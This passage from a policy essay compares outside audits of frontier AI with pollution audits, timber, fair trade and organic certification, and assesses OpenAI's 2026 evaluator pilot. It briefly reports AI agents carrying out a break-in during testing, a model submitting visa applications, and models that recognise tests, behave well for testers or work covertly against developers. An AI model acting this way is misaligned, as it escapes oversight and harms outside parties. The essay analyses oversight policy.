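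Some organisations and government bodies test the models themselves, including METR, Britain's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Their results are more informative about danger, but only for the version they tested. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers adjust their models almost every week, so a test report can soon describe a model that nobody uses any more.

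Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its public release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them.

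A compliance audit, the kind Illinois will require, can catch a company that skipped a test only if the company committed to that test in its framework.

No outsider appears to routinely certify that a frontier model's risk is acceptably low, although this is what most people would want to know. An auditor would have to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened and decide how much risk society should accept. Engineers can help with the estimate, but they have no special authority to make the decision.

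### Honest auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The trial, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

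Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around $800. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

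The researchers left about half the plants under this system and changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this would happen but not where.
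4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors in the most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and those in the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable than a very clean result. The changes reduced false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

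Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, or about a fifth of the usual variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit. More accurate audits might have changed much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

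Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat measurements alone would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. But before the trial, Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though the state already had licensed auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and severe penalties on paper.

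### Outside assessors at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

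OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models work covertly against their developers.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
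- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

OpenAI chose all four assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it also approves the individual staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution for a company with valuable secrets, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a critic. OpenAI does not seem to have sought lenient assessors. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, called them four good picks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). But OpenAI or the next company to do this could choose worse ones.

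Transluce is accepting no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks. Declining payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But Transluce also hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled the details, so it has some reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI.

Goodfire's work with OpenAI may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent audit. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

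### What the assessors can see and publish

Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern about a manager may be reluctant to raise it if OpenAI has to be involved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards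 yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement had offered Apollo access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage. A company can use such wording to narrow an audit without breaking its written promise. The wording may also explain why the two sides expected different things.

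Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the company, receives the full version. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will not see some of the most important findings.

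Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. Readers can then see where a report is weak, although they still can't see the missing evidence.

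### Penalties and repeat tests

Auditors in Gujarat could lose their licence for a false report, but AI evaluators do not need a licence, and Transluce's published terms do not mention any penalty for errors. Letting victims of an AI accident sue the auditor would give auditors more reason to be careful. But a small non-profit facing a billion-dollar claim might refuse the work, or write a report too cautious to be useful. Losing the right to perform audits seems a more proportionate penalty.

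Repeat tests would be fairly easy to arrange for some AI evaluations because developers can store an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. If an auditor ran 200 tests of whether a model will help someone break into a computer, a second team could rerun 40 of them without telling the auditor in advance which ones. The auditor would lose pay or future work if its results were regularly more favourable to the company than the second team's.

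However, a repeat test misses any mistake that both testers make. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A model that recognises a test could likewise behave well for both teams. A second team also can't check a finding about a company's safety culture just by repeating a measurement, because the finding depends on judgement and on what employees were willing to say.

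### The dispute over contact with METR

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the break-in, and did not disclose its specific reasons.

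The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. The letter says that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material.

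Wang's case had little to do with outside auditors. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

The public can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Companies need to stop staff from sharing secrets, even with well-meaning outsiders. But if the rules were still being written, employees could not have known exactly what they were allowed to tell METR. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three firings, the remaining employees may tell the next auditor less. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is right.

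They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI has kept working with METR, which is one of the four organisations in the November pilot, but it has given the assessors far less access than Altman promised in September.

### Two plans to license private regulators

No law requires OpenAI's pilot, so the company can change or end it. Two proposals would give outside checks a legal basis without making a government agency do all the checking.

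The more ambitious one, from Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would create an industry of private regulators. They argue that governments are too slow to write good technical rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets companies make choices that belong to elected governments. Their plan would work roughly like this for a bank that uses AI to approve payments:

1. The government sets a result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments.
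2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve this result.
3. Every bank must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. One regulator might write rules and inspect records, while another might build software that samples the bank's payments automatically.
4. The government audits the regulators against the result it set.

This division of work makes sense for payments because the government can count the frauds. It is harder to apply to frontier AI, where a government can't compare two regulators by how many catastrophes each allowed, since it hopes there will be none. It would have to use substitute measures, such as how often models escape from test environments, and a regulator could do well on these while missing a more serious danger.

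Ball proposes voluntary oversight of AI developers by private bodies that the government has authorised. Only developers that such a body certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could not successfully sue the developer for failing to prevent it.

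The protection would not extend to consumer protection or civil rights law. It probably would not cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during testing. Ball would certify the whole company, including its research practices and the models that only its staff use, instead of a particular model. Certificates would then not go out of date with the next model update.

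Ball's plan would protect certified developers from liability, a protection that European officials refused to give importers of certified timber. It would appeal most to companies that expect the most misuse of their models. This is acceptable if the standard is strict enough to change how those companies behave or keep them out.

Both proposals are linked to companies they would affect. Clark works at Anthropic, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, Ball has since joined OpenAI. Governments should be careful about letting the industry design its own supervision, though these ties do not make the arguments wrong.

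### Shopping for a lenient certifier

In both systems, developers would choose among competing private bodies, and the easiest way to win customers might be to ask less of them. Ball expects the bodies to compete partly on cost. In Gujarat, competition on cost pushed the price of an audit below the cost of measuring pollution properly.

Both proposals address this with government supervision. Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit the private regulators and to set rules that protect competition and integrity. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". A government could go further and end the legal protection of every developer that a careless certifier had approved, which would give developers a strong reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation. But this works only if the government notices the carelessness before a disaster. The regulator in Gujarat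 failed to stop false reports even though it could revoke an auditor's licence.

The measures that worked in Gujarat are hard to combine with a market for certification. Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a lenient certifier, but it also prevents a good certifier from winning customers through better methods, which is the main reason to have competing certifiers. There are also very few qualified evaluators to assign, and people move between evaluation organizations and developers. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. OpenAI's pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but these don't increase the number of qualified evaluators.

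A compromise would let developers choose their main certifier while the government picks a second team at random to repeat some of the work. The government would pay the second team from a fund that all developers contribute to. Certifiers could still compete on speed and technical skill, but leniency would be riskier for them. The government would need enough expertise of its own to judge who was right when the two teams disagreed.

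## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

Auditors are more honest when the company they check cannot choose them, but honest checking is only one condition that might decide whether a standard becomes law or changes conduct. The table compares the eight cases on seven such conditions. It adds organic food, where private rules became law and still affect how farmers work. A "gate" is a point, such as a port or a stock exchange, where a public authority can turn away a product or a company.

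| Case | Firms gain if rivals are bound | Authority controls a gate | Rule is testable | Checkers are independent | Breach has a cost | Scandal or accident | Most of the industry joined | Binding? | Substantive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest certification | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, on legality | Partly |
| Conflict minerals | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only after the law | Yes | Little |
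| Fair trade | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No, except in France | A little |
| Sustainability disclosure | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, then cut back | Emissions figures only |
| AI frameworks in law | Yes | EU only | Partly | Not yet | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | In 2026 | Yes | No | Occasionally |
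| White House AI pledges | Partly | Informally | Partly | Not yet | No | In 2026 | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Outside audits of AI | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Not yet | In Illinois, from 2028 | Unknown |
| *Organic food* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |

The entries in the table are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them. Fair trade inspectors, for example, count as partly independent because they do not belong to the cooperatives they inspect but depend on those cooperatives' fees.

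Organic food fully meets five of the conditions, more than any other case, and is the clearest success on both outcomes. In most of the other cases the two outcomes differ, probably because the conditions that help a standard become law are mostly not the ones that make it work.

### What gets a standard into law

Firms that already follow a standard have a reason to support a law that would cost their rivals more than it costs them. Organic growers asked for a legal definition because cheats were undercutting them. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Willing firms make it easier to pass a law, but legislators can also bind an unwilling industry. The best example is the conflict minerals rule, which manufacturers fought in court and which is still in force 14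 years later. Firms that support a law rarely want it to be stricter than their own practice, so their support is a sign that it will pass, but not that it will change much.

A gate also makes a law more likely, especially when the harm happens abroad. European officials cannot police a forest in Myanmar, but they can penalise the company that imports its timber. SB 53 is the main counterexample, because it became law although no Californian official can block a model's release. A gate changes conduct only if officials are prepared to close it. Under the conflict minerals rule, a company that does not know where its tin came from can stay on the stock exchange as long as it files its report.

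A scandal usually leads to a standard, but the standard may be voluntary. The Alar scare helped organic farmers get a law. *Human Rights Due Diligence and Evolution of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* recounts how campaigns against sweatshops in the mid-1990s led instead to private labour schemes such as Social Accountability International. The chapter adds that a crisis can push an industry to regulate itself, partly to pre-empt stricter rules.

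The Hugging Face break-in was followed by both legislation and a voluntary agreement in a single month. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, citing "recent incidents" (Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Twenty days later, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. A smaller incident prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications.

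SB 53 became law a year before any of these events, so legislators don't need an accident to act. State lawmakers were also working on audits before the break-in, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Scandals seem to affect the timing of government rules more than their content.

Wide participation is a poor predictor of whether a voluntary standard becomes binding or decays into a label. Most large American companies had aligned their climate reports with the TCFD recommendations before regulators borrowed them, and the leading AI developers had published frameworks before California required them. But only a small minority of farmers were organic when Congress legislated. Responsible Care covered a whole trade association, and its members cut pollution no faster than outsiders did. Wide participation can show legislators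 that a rule is workable, but in the experiment on environmental pledges it also reduced support for a stricter law.

### What makes a standard change conduct

A rule is more likely to change conduct if outsiders can test whether a company followed it. British companies cut their emissions after they had to publish a few figures, while voluntary climate reports contained a lot of empty talk. Fair trade is the best counterexample, because buyers followed a testable rule by paying the required price, but growers still gained little.

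Making a rule testable does little to help it become law, and making it precise may even hurt its chances. In 1999, a French working group began trying to write a national framework for fair trade. The effort had collapsed by 2005 because members disagreed about how far they could dilute the standards, according to *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* (Harris, 2021). The group published a non-binding manual instead. California avoided that disagreement by letting each AI developer write its own framework.

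The trial in Gujarat showed that independent checkers make reports more truthful, and the dirtiest plants there also polluted less. But researchers found no overall benefit from Responsible Care's outside certification, perhaps because members had set their own targets. Independent checking therefore predicts changed conduct only where the rule is demanding and someone acts on a bad report. It does not predict whether a standard becomes law, since California and New York both dropped the audit clauses from their bills and passed the rest.

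Some auditors want stricter rules for their own trade. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Both authors sell audits and might gain from stricter rules, but Gujarat's cut-price audits suggest that their concern is justified.

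California has started to address this problem. One of its September laws creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, Transparency Coalition reports. The other asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations". A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

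The penalty for a breach is probably the best single predictor of changed conduct. Timber importers face penalties, and a court sentenced an organic fraudster to ten years in prison. The due diligence duty for conflict minerals lost much of its legal force when SEC staff relaxed enforcement in 2017. The penalty doesn't predict whether a law passes, because legislators can reduce it to get a bill through, as California did with SB 53.

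OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the counterexample, since the company's framework carried no legal penalty. But OpenAI had just been involved in a hacking incident, and a company can lose customers, investors or a lawsuit without breaking a safety law. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Duball reports. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors could also bring claims over a false statement about safety.

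### Which cases moved

| | Changes conduct | Changes little, or no evidence yet |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Organic food; forest certification, through timber law; emissions figures | Conflict minerals; narrative sustainability reports; AI frameworks in law |
| Not legally binding | Fair trade, slightly; AI companies' own frameworks, occasionally | White House AI pledges; outside audits of AI |

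Organic food, timber and emissions reporting all began with voluntary standards that later became binding. In each case the law covered something officials could at least partly test, and breaking it had some consequence. The timber standards became binding only in part, because the law covered whether timber was legal and left good forest management to private labels.

AI frameworks became binding in California in January 2026, but nobody has yet shown that this changed what developers do. Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028. Conflict minerals reporting was binding from the start and has since become weaker, though the law has not been repealed. Fair trade's legal status has hardly changed outside France.

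Two cases also moved away from binding rules. Biden's order to AI developers lasted less than 15 months, and its end left only the voluntary pledges. The EU exempted most of the companies it had planned to cover under its reporting law. Such reversals don't necessarily undo everything the rules changed. Marx and Otteburn found that the Global Organic Textile Standard had extended due diligence to all its members, including the majority that no due diligence law covers. They expect private standards to keep such changes even if legislators repeal the law.

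### How far nine cases can be trusted

The table has only nine rows, but seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. Several conditions also occur together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Organic food had a gate, a testable rule and heavy penalties. It might have succeeded with only two of these, or because of something the table leaves out, such as farmers who could vote. Whoever fills in the table already knows how each case turned out, which makes it easy to find a "yes" in the successful ones.

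The choice of cases is biased too. Hundreds of voluntary sustainability standards exist, and the eight cases come from the few that people have studied or argued about. A scheme that no company joined may have left no record. The comparison therefore probably overstates how often voluntary standards become law, and it may miss a condition that the forgotten schemes lacked.

The eight cases are not independent, and for statistical purposes they may count as only five or six. New York copied California's text, and the California law drew on the companies' frameworks. The same few developers appear in all four AI rows, and two of those rows concern much the same documents. The textile standard's rules changed after the OECD compared them with its own guidance.

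A good private standard may be a result of the law as well as a reason for it. *Dynamic governance interactions* (Gulbrandsen, 2014) found that governments responded differently to forest and fisheries certification but strengthened the private programmes in both fields. FSC and PEFC revised their rules after the EU legislated on timber.

The outcomes could also change within a year or two. In early 2024 the table would have shown AI frameworks as purely voluntary and European sustainability reporting as a growing success. By 2028 the EU may have enforced its Deforestation Regulation, and Illinois should have its first audits. The findings about testable rules and penalties are better supported than the rest, because they are also based on studies with comparison groups, such as those of British emissions, American mines and Indian factories.

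### Where AI differs from timber and coffee

SB 53's main duties cover only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A regulator could inspect all of them every year, whereas the EU requires inspections of at least 1% of timber importers from low-risk countries. Being able to inspect every company makes voluntary standards more likely to become binding. The small number of developers also creates a risk of superficial audits, because auditors have so few possible clients that losing one would hurt their business.

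**Fast-changing systems.** AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A developer may replace its model several times in the year between audits, while a forest changes little. Fast change makes hollowing more likely because legislators who fear that their rules will become outdated tend to regulate procedures, which a company can follow without reducing the danger.

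**AI safety has no agreed measure of the harm prevented.** Nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety framework prevented the way companies count tonnes of carbon. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, an essay about misleading safety claims, argued that outsiders can look at a company's emissions but can't objectively say that an AI company is "doing it wrong". The essay's author replied that people also disagree about the right approach to climate and animal welfare. That is true, but those disputes at least have figures that both sides can use. The lack of a measure is probably the strongest reason to expect hollow AI standards.

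AI raises national security concerns that coffee did not. The director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force, which has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Security concerns make binding rules more likely because officials already have powers such as export controls. But they also give officials a reason to keep the results secret, which could leave the public unable to tell whether the rules are strict or hollow. A government that fears falling behind China may also accept weak rules.

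An AI developer trains, tests and often runs its models itself, whereas a phone company has to trace its tantalum through a long supply chain. An auditor can therefore examine most of the important decisions at one company, which makes hollowing less likely. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer control what other people do with them.

### How much control should AI companies have?

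Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September 2026 to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority supervises American stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight.

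Fair trade's history is a warning about such bodies. In 2000 the American certifier let Starbucks use its seal although only 1% of the company's coffee met fair trade standards, Harris writes. The certifier's informal minimum had been 5%. The share later rose above 10%, so the compromise did increase fair trade sales. But Starbucks came to account for 32% of American fair trade imports, and it is hard for a certifier to be strict with such a large customer.

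Harris compared fair trade with AI in a comment on *Beware safety-washing*. When large companies became involved in fair trade, standards seem to have weakened and weak labels seem to have multiplied. He took this as a reason to limit and closely monitor AI companies' influence on safety decisions. But he called it "weak additional evidence" because the two fields are so different. He also guessed that excluding the companies entirely would be counterproductive.

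That caveat is sensible because the companies have most of the expertise and control access to the models. The Forest Stewardship Council includes its industry without letting it dominate by giving business interests only a third of the votes. An AI body could copy this by taking technical advice from developers, giving other people most of the votes, and letting the government reject its rules. If the developers chose the board and paid for the tests, the body would repeat fair trade's mistake and would have even fewer customers.

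### One framework and its auditor

In May 2026, OpenAI published a compliance document that covers SB 53, and it has promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Its framework is therefore already binding. Five conditions would have to hold for it to count as substantive as well.

1. **The enforceable document contains promises that OpenAI could clearly break.** One example would be a promise to stop training any model that reaches a stated level of hacking ability until outsiders have tested its containment. SB 53 does not require this. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could legally write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on both safety and accountability. California could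 still improve matters, since Ziosi and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices the state faces as it implements the law.
2. **The auditor tests models as well as reading records.** This has to include models that only OpenAI's staff use. An analysis by the California Assembly of the bill on verification organisations described two kinds of audit. One checks compliance with state law, and the other assesses a model against "an advanced safety standard". An audit of the first kind could approve a weak framework, so OpenAI would need the second kind as well.
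3. **OpenAI cannot shop for a lenient auditor.** Someone else should choose the auditor, or a second team should repeat some of its tests. OpenAI chose all four organisations in its current pilot.
4. **Bad findings reach someone who can act on them.** The White House accord sends the auditor's findings to a committee of OpenAI's own board. They would also have to go to the attorney general or another public body with the power to intervene.
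5. **Breaking a promise costs more than keeping it.** A $1 million fine is too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. California's public nuisance lawsuit might prove much more expensive, but it does not depend on the framework.

OpenAI does not yet clearly meet any of these conditions. A new California bill, the Assure Act, might help with the second. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to cover more of how they develop models (Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

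Even if OpenAI met all five, outsiders would still need evidence that the framework had changed a decision. The best evidence would be a case in which the auditor found a problem and OpenAI left the rule unchanged and delayed a profitable model until it had fixed the problem.
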